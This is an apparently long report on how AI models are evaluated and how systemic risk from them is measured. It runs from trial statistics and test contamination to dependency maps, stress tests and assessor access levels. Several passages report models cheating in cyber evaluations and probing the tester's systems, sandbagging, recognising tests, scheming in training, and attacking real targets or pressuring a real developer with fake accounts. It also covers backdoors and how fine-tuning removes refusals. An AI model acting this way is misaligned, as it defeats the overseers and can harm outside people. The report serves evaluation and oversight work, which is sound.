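Suppose an evaluator runs a model *n* times and it never misbehaves. If its true failure rate is *p*, and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

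(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes 300 trials without a failure could still fail 10,000 times in a million uses, and the leading assistants handle far more than a million requests a day. The true failure rate may be much lower, but 300 trials are too few to show that.

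Irregular, a company that tests unreleased models for frontier developers, found that models attacked real targets in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations (*Addressing Recent Incidents*). At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an evaluator who ran 300 simulations would have a 3% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. With 3,000 simulations the chance would be 26%, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 to reach 95%.

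The same arithmetic applies to capability. Twelve successes in twelve attempts imply a true success rate of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. At the same confidence level, ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, which is enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

All this assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble real use. Three hundred rewordings of one question are closer to a single trial than to 300, because whatever makes the model answer one safely probably makes it answer the others safely too.

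Attackers violate both assumptions because they look for the rare request that works and then reuse it, rather than sending a random sample. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Once that person publishes the successful prompt, thousands of others can copy it, and the model may fail on close to 100% of their attempts. Ordinary trials can't put an upper limit on that failure rate, however many the evaluator runs. The evaluator has to hire people to attack the model, and the result then depends on their skill and persistence.

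The way a model is used also changes without an attacker. A model that passed its tests as a chatbot may later gain access to email, payment systems or other agents. The bound of 3/*n* applied to the old use, and the evaluator has no trials of the new one.

### Weak elicitation

An evaluator who gives a model too little time or poor tools will underestimate it. AISI found that raising the usual limits on computing power changed the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress. In AISI's test of a 32-step network attack, Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps under the ordinary limit and 15.6 with extended time, according to LLM Wiki.

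A small update can also make a result obsolete. AISI reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, while the version it tested first solved it in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, that difference could be chance. But the later version also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that no previous model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

The best approach is to keep increasing the budget until the score stops rising, and to treat the final score as a minimum. This is expensive, and it doesn't help if a model underperforms on purpose (*sandbagging*). AISI has tested ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

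Scores can also be too high if the model cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. AISI now uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, but treats the detected rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Even a careful evaluator's pass rate is therefore weak evidence of what a model can do unless someone has checked how the model passed.

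### Contaminated test sets

A test set is *contaminated* if its questions appeared in a model's training data. The model may then do well from memory, so a high score on a safety test would be weak evidence of how it handles new requests.

One option is to keep the test questions secret, even from the developer. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes a pilot in which AVERI, the institute behind *Frontier AI Auditing*, ran previously unused questions on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Encrypted hardware hid the questions from Google and the model from AVERI. The pilot showed that the method can work on a small commercial model, though AVERI had to accept some code it could not inspect. The collaborators published no safety score. A general drawback of secret tests is that outsiders cannot judge whether the questions were any good.

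Another response is to publish everything and change the questions before using them. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., September 2026) takes this approach with an index that anyone can inspect and rerun.

### An open index of systemic risk

The index scores 18 models on the four systemic risks named in the EU's Code of Practice, using 1,188 questions from 19 public test sets. A model first answers each question as published, but these answers don't count towards its score because it may have memorised them. A program then rewords the question, makes it more or less formal, frames it differently, or asks the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, another language model places the same request in an invented workplace, with documents and earlier messages that add pressure to comply.

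Rewording the questions moved no model's average by more than 3.5 points out of 100. If the models had simply memorised safe answers to the published wording, their scores should have fallen further, although a model may still be able to use memorised answers after light rewording. Scores changed much more in the invented workplace scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 72.1 on the original questions to 51.5, while GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 79.9 to 88.1. A drop in these scenarios doesn't prove contamination, because they also give the model a new reason to comply.

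The index offers an average score and a worst-case score, which counts only the model's worst response across the changed versions of each question. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both average 72.4, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 50.3. The worst-case score better indicates what a determined attacker could get, since attackers also try several versions of a request.

The index can also take capability into account, on the reasoning that a careless model does more damage if it is a clever one. If *s* is a model's safety score, *c* its capability score and *w* the weight given to capability, the combined score is

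*s*^(1 − *w*) · (100 − *c*)^*w*.

Suppose one model has a safety score of 85 and a capability score of 60, and another has scores of 50 and 20. The first leads by 85 to 50 if capability has no weight, but the second leads by 63 to 58 if the weight, *w*, is one half. The test results don't determine the right weight, so a ranking of this sort always depends on someone's judgement about how much capability matters.

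Language models marked the answers that had no fixed key. Emmerson and colleagues compared these marks with those of two human raters using *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. On 95 responses, the human raters had a kappa of 0.82 with each other, and 0.78 and 0.79 with the two automated judges. On manipulation, their kappa with the judges fell to 0.66 and 0.71, compared with 0.79 between the humans. Agreement on loss of control was perfect, but the sample of five responses is too small for that to mean much.

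The two judges were models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies whose models ranked highest on the index. The judges agreed with the human raters, which makes strong favouritism unlikely, but a sample of 95 could easily miss a small bias.

More seriously, changing a question can change what it tests. A human rater compared 96 altered questions with their originals and judged that 83% kept the same harm, with 67% doing so for manipulation. Worst-case scoring adds to the problem because one faulty version can set the score for the whole question.

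The index is a useful public check on how readily models comply with dangerous requests. It doesn't show that a model is safe, and Emmerson and colleagues don't claim it does. But when they asked 21 people to try the dashboard, 20 felt they understood what the scores meant, while only 10 felt they understood what the scores did not represent.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave well only in the test. This mainly undermines tests of what a model tends to do, rather than tests of what it can do. A model that recognises Zero Energy as a test still has to break into the network to succeed, so recognising the test distorts the result only if the model holds back.

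Test environments reveal more than their designers expect. AISI ran an open-source agent in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, worked out who one of the human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

Test results can be hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Claude Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, and that newer models behaved better. But the two disagreed over whether the newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they had detected that they were being tested.

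Researchers can look for signs that a model recognises a test in its *chain of thought*, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. If they find none, that is only weak evidence that the model did not recognise the test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 mentioned being tested less often than GPT-5.5 did on the same set of tests. *We need 3rd party training run assessments* (Meinke, 2026) suggests that GPT-5.6 may have recognised the tests so easily that it no longer needed to write this down.

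Evaluators can build more realistic scenarios, but models may learn to recognize them as tests just as quickly. Examining the model's internal workings as well as its words is a stronger response, and in May 2026 Apollo Research argued for giving outsiders the access to do this. Apollo has also proposed a way to look for evidence before the model is finished.

### Assessing the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (July 2026) called for outsiders to examine how developers train a model as well as the version they release. Its main concern is *scheming*, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend while hiding its intentions or abilities.

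Apollo argues that tests of a finished model will miss scheming if the model is good at choosing when to misbehave and its reasoning is too obscure for people to predict what it would do in other situations. Earlier in training, the same model is likely to be clumsier. It may reason openly about how to get a high score from the program that grades its work, and sometimes misbehave when it is bound to be caught. Further training would penalise the obvious misbehaviour and reward shorter reasoning, so the evidence could be gone by release.

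The proposal has three tiers of assessment:

- **Checkpoints:** assessors test saved versions of the model from partway through training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them, or let them question the saved versions directly and follow up on what they find.
- **Data:** assessors inspect the example answers used in training, the tasks and scoring programs, and records of the model's attempts. This can reveal whether training actually rewarded scheming, which a checkpoint test cannot.
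- **Process:** assessors review a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

The process tier addresses a problem that even an honest developer could create. If the developer's staff see a model reasoning about cheating, they might train it on examples of more innocent-looking reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but after many such corrections the model may have learned to leave cheating out of its written reasoning while still doing it.

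The case for testing early versions of a model applies only to properties that are hard to detect in the final version and easier to detect earlier. Meinke, Apollo's head of research, thinks scheming is more likely than not one of these properties, but says he is very uncertain. He accepts that early versions hardly matter for anything a test of the final model can settle, such as whether it uses slurs, because only the released model can harm the public.

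A model might also begin scheming after training, through its reasoning during use, and the training run would then contain no evidence of it. MINT Research notes that Alex Mallen, commenting on the proposal, considers this somewhat more plausible than deception that arises in training. Meinke doubts it because the model would need a stable hidden goal and an accurate idea of how closely people were watching it, and he does not expect it to work these out by reasoning alone.

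Developers have a more practical objection, which is that their training methods are among their most valuable secrets. Bulk data can stay on the developer's machines, but an assessor will remember a technique that can be described in two sentences. Apollo suggests starting with old training runs, or with the small amount of data used between two checkpoints that behave differently. It also admits that nobody yet knows how to do these assessments properly, or how much corrective training is too much. Developers have little reason to give access to outsiders who haven't learned to do this work, though outsiders need that access to learn.

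Developers monitor their own training, but imperfectly. According to MINT Research, Anthropic has acknowledged that its checks before and during training missed some faulty training tasks until the model had already trained on them. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI reported that cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that later training had reinforced it. METR could not check this in its independent review because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The public therefore had only OpenAI's account of how it arose, which was the most important thing to know for preventing a repeat.

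The first tier, at least, is feasible. Apollo tested checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3. In one scenario that involved breaking a promise, an early checkpoint sided with the scoring program against the developer's wishes 40% of the time, and a late one did so 87% of the time, which shows that a tendency can change greatly during training. Apollo fears that evidence could disappear before release, but this result isn't an example of that, because the tendency was stronger in the later checkpoint.

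Apollo intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Even so, the checkpoint tier requires little of developers, and the METR case is a good argument for trying it.

### Short deadlines

Developers want to release a model soon after they finish it, which leaves outsiders little time to test it. Irregular usually has about 48 to 72 hours to run at least thousands of simulations. AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took four days. Twelve attempts at the median length of 15.4 hours would have taken nearly eight days in a row, so AISI must have run several at once. With the slower GPT-6 Astra, a single median run would have taken most of a 48-hour deadline. AISI had no time to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release because Anthropic did not submit it (Jones, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, 2026).

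More computers can shorten the runs, but they are much less help to the people who must notice a setup error, read what the model did, and design a new test when a result looks odd. AISI has released a tool that saves some time by continuing tests only where estimates are still imprecise.

OpenAI sometimes asks outsiders to review its methods and evidence instead of running their own tests. *Strengthening safety with external testing* defends this practice for large worst-case experiments that need equipment few others have. A good reviewer can find gaps in such an experiment, but still depends on the developer for the data. It is better to start outside tests earlier, on checkpoints during training, and use the final days before release to confirm that the released model behaves the same way.

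### When tests reach real networks

Haste and realism can also make a test dangerous to people outside it. In one of Irregular's evaluations, a model had to help a fictional employee steal data from a fictional company. Irregular had invented the company's name and believed nobody was using it, but it matched a real domain. The test environment also had unintended access to the internet. In a handful of runs, models from several developers attacked the real domain and gained access to a live database. One of Irregular's customers disclosed the problem on 30 July 2026. Irregular says it has fixed the fault and notified those affected.

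The models had instructions to attack a simulated target and apparently treated the real one as part of the exercise. This is the reverse of the usual worry about test recognition, because a model may do real damage if it treats everything around it as part of a test.

AISI had a similar failure in July. During a cyber evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, but the developer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI found no resulting harm and searched about 40,000 records of past evaluations for similar behaviour.

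Real attackers use the internet, and Irregular argues that some tests lose much of their value without it, although cutting every test off would be simplest. AISI's later supply-chain test avoided the danger by simulating every action, though a model may find a simulation easier to recognise. Evaluators should use isolation or simulation by default. They should allow live connections only for questions they can't answer otherwise, and only to a short list of approved addresses. They should also recheck every invented name before each run, since someone may have registered it since the last one.

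Hacking tests are hard to monitor because nearly everything the model does looks like an attack, so ordinary security software raises alarms constantly. Irregular's incidents usually began hundreds of steps into a run. An evaluator who reads the records only after the run ends can report such an attack but is too late to stop it. AISI is now building real-time monitoring and tighter network controls into its evaluations.

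## Measuring risk across many systems

A tester may find nothing wrong with a trading program that limits a fund's losses by selling when prices fall. But if a thousand funds run the same program, their sales can cause a flash crash. The danger depends on how many funds use the program and how much they own, which no test of the program can measure.

Model evaluations estimate what a model can do and how often it fails, so a model can pass every test and still contribute to systemic risk. To judge that risk, an assessor also needs to know who relies on the model, what they would do without it, and how their reactions would affect one another. Five methods can help, though researchers and regulators have barely begun to apply some of them to AI.

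| Method | Data needed | Calculation | Result | Who could do it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency mapping | Supplier contracts, including the suppliers' own suppliers | Each supplier's share of users or activity | A map of shared dependencies and a concentration score | Financial supervisors |
| Stress test | A dependency map and firms' fallback plans | Services lost in an imagined failure | Which services stop, and for how long | Central banks |
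| Simulation | Copies of AI agents and rules for their surroundings | Many runs of their interactions | How often the whole group becomes unstable | Universities, government institutes |
| Incident reporting | Failures, near misses and amount of use | Rates and clusters for each model | Early signs of a shared fault | Regulators, non-profit databases |
| Population study | Outcomes for people with more and less exposure to AI | The difference between the groups | An estimate of the effect on society | Universities, statistics offices |

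### Mapping who depends on what

A dependency map records which organisations use which software, which models that software runs on, and which cloud companies host the models. An assessor can then measure concentration at each layer with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Here s₁ is the first supplier's share of the users, s₂ the second's, and so on. H is 1 if one supplier serves everyone and 1/n if n suppliers have equal shares. So 1/H is the number of suppliers with equal shares that would give the same concentration.

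Suppose ten banks buy customer-service assistants from five software firms, two banks to each firm. Four of the firms build on model A and the fifth on model B. Both models run on the same cloud.

| Layer | Shares | H | Equivalent number of equal suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firms | 20% each | 0.20 | 5 |
| Models | 80% and 20% | 0.68 | 1.5 |
| Cloud | 100% | 1 | 1 |

An assessor who looked only at the banks' own contracts would find five equal suppliers. Following the supply chain further would show that a fault in model A could affect eight banks and a cloud failure could affect all ten. Banks, too, must consider their dependence on model developers even when they buy from another software supplier, as Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) notes.

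The result also depends on whether the assessor counts banks or payments. If one of the two banks on model B handles 46% of all payments and the other nine banks handle 6% each, model B supports 52% of payments, although it serves only a fifth of the banks.

Some of the best public figures on supplier concentration come from British finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, surveyed 196 firms in 2026. The three largest suppliers accounted for 79% of the cloud and computing relationships the firms reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) put the top three's share of cloud providers at 73%, but the regulators caution against comparing the two figures directly because the respondents and the scope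 of the survey changed. A top-three share is also a crude measure because it doesn't show how the three suppliers divide it. H, the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares, is about 0.21 if three equal suppliers hold 79% of a market and many tiny ones hold the rest, but about 0.62 if one supplier holds nearly all of that 79%.

In the 2024 survey, the top three model providers had a 44% share. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), a later international survey, named the developers and found that 76% of responding financial firms used OpenAI's models, 57% used Google's and 35% used Anthropic's. At least 33% must therefore use both OpenAI and Google. Whether that makes them safer depends on why they use both. Suppose each model has an independent 2% chance of being unavailable on a given day. A bank that keeps one as a backup for the other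 has a 0.04% chance of being left with neither. A bank that needs both, one for fraud detection and the other for customer service, has about a 4% chance of losing at least one. Both banks would give the same answer to a survey that only asks which models they use.

A map should also group firms by the technology they share rather than by how they use it. EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* reports on a European Central Bank paper that supports this approach. Based on the paper's findings, a bank that scores borrowers and a fund that manages portfolios can share a weakness if both rely on the same technology.

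The EU's financial supervisors are best placed to draw such a map. EU financial firms keep registers of their technology contracts, and the supervisors used these to choose which suppliers to oversee, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). No comparable register seems to exist for hospitals or employers, so a researcher would have to ask firms one by one to find out how many of their hiring tools run on the same model.

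### Stress tests

In a stress test, a bank supervisor invents a severe but plausible event, asks each bank how it would cope, and examines all the answers together. Three events would be especially useful to test for AI: a model becomes unavailable overnight because of a court order or a bankruptcy, an attacker corrupts it, or it starts making the same mistake everywhere it is used.

The harm a failure causes depends heavily on how soon people notice it. Suppose each of the eight banks on model A also uses it to decide 1,000 loan applications a day. If the model is unavailable for two days, 16,000 applicants get their decisions late. If instead a faulty update makes it wrongly reject one more applicant in every hundred, and nobody notices for 200 days, it wrongly rejects an extra 16,000 people, many of whom will never learn that anything went wrong.

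Supervisors also need to check whether the banks' plans can all work at once, because each plan can look sensible on its own. If all eight banks switched to model B, which normally serves two others, its load would rise fivefold and it might fail as well.

A supervisor could test for corruption or shared error by having banks feed wrong answers into a copy of their decision process and time how long staff take to notice. This would require access to the banks but not to the model.

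No supervisor appears to have published results from a stress test of this kind for AI. The Bank of England has come closest. In October 2026, it was considering a test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026). In November, it said it would include threats from frontier AI in its 2027 operational resilience test, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports. The Bank is also preparing an exercise in which financial authorities practise coordinating their response to simultaneous cyber incidents. Since the 2027 test concerns sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption they cause, it will probably reveal more about attacks than about a model that makes undetected errors at every bank.

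An accidental test of how much people depend on an AI system came in spring 2023, when OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks after the country's data protection authority objected to it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the coding output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by around half in the first two business days and then recovered. Many people in Italy used tools to get round the block, so the recovery doesn't prove that the programmers could manage without ChatGPT. They had also had only a few months to become dependent on it.

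### Simulating many agents

To test AI agents together, researchers need an artificial market or network where many of them can interact. They run it repeatedly with different starting conditions and record how often something goes badly wrong, such as a price collapse.

Testing systems together can reveal risks that testing each one alone would miss. In a simple example, ten trading agents each sell once, as soon as the price has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by one percentage point. The first agent sells after a fall of 1%, the second after 2%, and so on up to 10%. If bad news lowers the price by 1%, the first agent sells, taking the fall to 2%. That makes the second agent sell, and the chain continues until the price is down 11%. If the third agent had waited for a fall of 4%, the chain would have stopped at 3%. Someone testing the third agent alone would see no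 important difference between the two settings.

*AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news article, describes a more realistic simulation from the Wharton School. The trading programs did not communicate, but by repeatedly responding to one another's moves, they gradually reached a result that amounted to price manipulation. An assessor examining one system at a time would find this hard to detect, because the programs exchange no messages and have no instruction to collude.

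However, small changes to a simulation's settings can greatly change its results. In the small example, changing one agent's setting by a single point cuts the total fall from 11% to 3%. A simulation with invented agents can therefore show that a danger is possible but provides little evidence of how likely it is. Researchers would need the agents that firms actually use, and trading firms guard theirs closely. They would also need to check that the simulation reproduces known events, such as the 2010 flash crash, before relying on it to predict new ones.

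The Wharton result is also ahead of practice in Britain. DIGIT reports that only 2% of the 105 firms that completed the full British survey had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for sensitive activities such as executing trades or initiating payments. This is a good time to run simulations because the results can still influence how firms design their agents. Simulations are needed beyond trading too, since the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that recent incidents have illustrated how difficult it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

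### Counting incidents and near misses

Suppose forty hospitals each report one odd recommendation from their software. No single report looks important, but together they are strong evidence of a common fault if they all involve the same version of the same model. An incident database can reveal this pattern only if its reports include the model and version, which the hospitals may not know.

Incident counts alone can mislead because they don't account for how much each model is used. Suppose a database holds 40 incidents for model A and 10 for model B, but people have used A 100 million times and B 10 million times. The rate is 0.4 per million uses for A and 1 per million for B, so B has the worse record. Developers have the usage figures but seldom publish them in enough detail for this calculation.

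The AI Incident Database, a public collection run by a non-profit organisation, has recorded more than a thousand incidents, largely from press reports. It is useful for finding examples, but a rise in recorded incidents may mean only that journalists are paying more attention. The database is unlikely to include harm that journalists cannot see, such as the rejection of a job applicant who never learns why.

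Researchers can estimate how much such databases miss with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one database has *a* incidents, a second has *b*, and *m* appear in both, the estimated total is

N = ab / m.

If one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 30 appear in both, the capture-recapture estimate of the total is 1,000. Together the databases contain 320 incidents, so they would have missed about two-thirds. The formula assumes that the databases collect incidents independently. If both rely on the same newspapers, they will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

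Mandatory reporting gives better data. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms to report serious technology failures. Outside suppliers caused a third of the failures in the first annual report (Walker, 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*). The figure covers information technology in general, so it does not show how many failures involved AI. But it suggests that a supervisor who examines only the financial firms will miss the origin of many of their problems.

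Near misses are more common than disasters, so a database that includes them grows faster. In American aviation, pilots and others report them confidentially to a system run by NASA, which has received more than two million reports since 1976. People who report promptly get some protection from penalties. AI has no reporting system on that scale, and a developer has little reason to disclose a near miss when doing so could lead to a lawsuit.

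### Comparing exposed and unexposed people

No single report will reveal an effect that builds up slowly, so researchers have to compare groups. The usual method is called *difference-in-differences*:

effect = (change in the exposed group) − (change in the unexposed group).

If unemployment rises from 5% to 8% among workers whose jobs AI can do, and from 5% to 6% among other workers, the estimated effect of AI is two percentage points. Subtracting the second change removes the effect of anything that happened to both groups, such as a recession. Kreitmeir and Raschky used this method in Italy, with programmers in other countries as the unexposed group.

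Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, made a similar comparison with records from the largest American payroll software provider. In the August 2025 version, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. They allowed for shocks to individual firms, but the groups may still have differed for other reasons, such as the end of a hiring boom in technology. The comparison also cannot show which developer's models were responsible.

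Small effects require enormous samples. Suppose a slanted assistant changes one vote in 200 in a close two-party election. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need about 157,000 voters in each group:

*n* ≈ 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.005² ≈ 157,000.

The 0.25 is the variance of a vote equally likely to go either way, and the 0.005 is the effect. Detecting an effect half as large would require four times the sample. The calculation also assumes that people were randomly assigned to use the assistant, but people choose their assistants, and those who choose a particular one may already have had different politics from those who don't.

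Developers can avoid that problem by giving a new version to randomly chosen users first. Outsiders usually have to wait for a ban or for a launch that reaches some countries before others. Their time is also limited because the unexposed group shrinks as AI spreads. Even people who never use a chatbot read articles written with one and compete for jobs with people who do. Researchers should start collecting data before a product is widely used, even if they don't yet know which effects to look for.

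### Who caused the harm, and who has the data

A population study may show that AI harmed people without showing whose AI it was. The usual legal test for causation is whether the harm would have happened but for one party's action. This test fails when several causes combine.

Suppose a region's hospitals can cope with ten closures but not eleven. On the same day, a fault in one developer's model closes six hospitals and a fault in another's closes a different six. The region would have coped if either fault had been absent, so a test that removes one fault at a time makes each developer fully responsible. If each fault had instead closed twelve different hospitals, the region would not have coped even with one fault removed, and the test would hold neither developer responsible for the greater disaster. Splitting the blame equally is possible, but it is a decision about fairness that can't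 be derived from the data.

Users complicate matters further. A hospital, for example, may have ignored the developer's instructions or failed to keep a backup. When harm builds slowly, by the time anyone measures it the developer may have replaced the model dozens of times and users may have switched between rival assistants. A developer that lets anyone download its model may not know who is running it.

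The data are also split among organizations. A developer's usage logs record what people asked the model and what it answered, but not whether a patient recovered or an applicant found work. Hospitals and employers know more about outcomes but less about the model. Researchers need to link the two kinds of data, but developers have good reason to keep the logs private, since they contain customers' business secrets and people's medical and personal questions.

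Customers often lack deep knowledge of the AI systems they buy. In the 2026 British survey, 24% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they bought, compared with 77% for those they built (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). This matters because outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms rated most important, up from 35% in 2024. 81% of respondents relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for information about these systems.

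Regulators are also asking banks directly about AI agents, Chinese-built models and plans for recovering from cyberattacks, according to *US and European regulators question banks about AI agents and cyber risks* (Constantin, 2026). But a bank cannot give a regulator information that its supplier has withheld, so it makes sense to ask the supplier.

### Powers over critical suppliers

Financial regulators can already do this for some technology companies. Under DORA and Britain's critical third parties regime, authorities pick out suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once and oversee them directly.

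| | EU: DORA | UK: critical third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates suppliers | The three European financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Suppliers designated | 19, in November 2025 | Nine: four in July 2026 and five in November 2026 |
| Dedicated AI developers among them | None | None |
| Main powers | Request information, investigate, inspect and make recommendations, with fines in some circumstances | Make binding rules, require information and give directions |

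The EU's criteria resemble the questions in a dependency map. According to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025), they include the impact of a large failure at the supplier, the importance of the financial firms that rely on it, and how concentrated that reliance is. Regulators also consider whether firms could switch to another supplier.

Neither regime has designated a company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Both have designated the cloud businesses of Google, Microsoft and Amazon, whose parent companies also develop AI models. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) lists Oracle, BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 as the other suppliers designated in Britain. British oversight covers only the specific services that are critical to finance, so the designation of Google's cloud arm doesn't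 give regulators a general right to examine how Google trains its models.

The European list may soon grow to include dedicated AI developers, though there is no timetable. At a conference in Paris on 2 December 2026, officials said these developers would probably meet the criteria in future. According to Business Quarter, Marc Andries, who helps direct DORA oversight, said AI companies had shown interest in joining.

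Designation would let supervisors ask a developer which financial firms depend on its models, including through other software companies, and what happened in past outages. They could use the answers to build the dependency map and then a realistic stress test. The EU and British authorities signed an agreement in January 2026 to cooperate on overseeing critical suppliers, so they might be able to combine parts of their maps.

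But these powers have limits. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over American cloud providers, even though the list includes some of their European subsidiaries. The same difficulty would arise with developers whose staff and computers are mostly in the United States. The regimes also focus on keeping financial services running. A supervisor could use them to ask how a bank would cope without a model, but would have a weaker basis for demanding the logs needed to study a model's effect on voters. Some other authority would need its own powers to cover hiring tools and hospital software.

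## What assessors need to see and how secrets are protected

Suppose an outside tester asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous virus, and it refuses. If the underlying model can't provide the instructions, the public is safe even if someone steals the model. If it can, but was trained to refuse or a separate filter blocked the question, safety depends on a safeguard that someone may get past. A tester who can use only the public product sees the same refusal in both cases. To tell which is true, the tester needs a version of the model without safeguards, which developers have good reasons not to give to strangers.

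### What each kind of access reveals

Most assessors have *black-box access*, meaning they can send a model questions and read its answers but can't look inside it. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, and much of the later debate starts from their paper. *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, took a milder position. It accepted that outsiders can do some evaluations without the developer's help but will sometimes need access to parts of the system.

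*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. Casper is a co-author, so the proposal develops the 2024 argument and isn't an independent check on it.

The levels of access follow from how a language model works. Its *weights* are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training and then fixes. Given a question, the model uses them to compute temporary numbers, its *activations*, and finally a score for every possible next word. *Grey-box access* lets an assessor see some of these scores and activations and *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further on examples the assessor chooses. *White-box access* lets the assessor see and change all the activations. It also includes *gradients*, which measure how a small change in one number would affect the output.

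| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1: black-box | Questions and answers, sometimes with written reasoning or with safeguards off | The model's standing instructions, a list of safeguards, brief statements about internal tests | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2: grey-box | Word scores, some activations, fine-tuning | The share of dangerous material in the training data, test methods, filter performance | Large jumps in capability |
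| AL3: white-box | All activations and gradients, custom training methods | Full test reports, a detailed breakdown of the training data, the filters themselves | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

Even black-box access can give assessors much more than customers get. Assessors can test a version without safeguards to find out what knowledge the model contains. They can also read its raw chain of thought, which can show whether a wrong answer came from a lack of knowledge or from deliberate withholding. Neither requires the developer to reveal how the model works internally.

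Grey-box access helps with rare behaviour. Suppose that a model has a 40% chance of choosing each successive word of a particular ten-word answer. Its chance of giving the whole answer is

0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 9,500. An assessor who could only ask the question repeatedly would need about 29,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that answer once. An assessor with the word scores can calculate the probability in a single pass. The calculation covers only that exact wording, though, and a model can usually give the same dangerous advice in many different ways.

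Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that a model's training has hidden. If a few hundred examples are enough to make a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, the model already contained most of the answer and its refusal was easy to remove. This test matters most for models that anyone can download or that customers can fine-tune, since users can remove refusals the same way.

Some faults are almost impossible to find from the outside. A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. If the trigger is a phrase of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Assessors with access to the model's internals can use gradients to see which changes to the input push the model towards the hidden behaviour. This doesn't guarantee success, but Charnock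 and colleagues cite research in which attacks that used a model's internals uncovered capabilities that questioning had missed.

White-box access could also help assessors test models that recognise when they are being tested, as Apollo Research (2026) argues. Assessors might look for activations that usually accompany deception, even when the model's answers seem honest. The method is promising, but assessors first have to establish what those activations mean, and a mistake could produce false reassurance.

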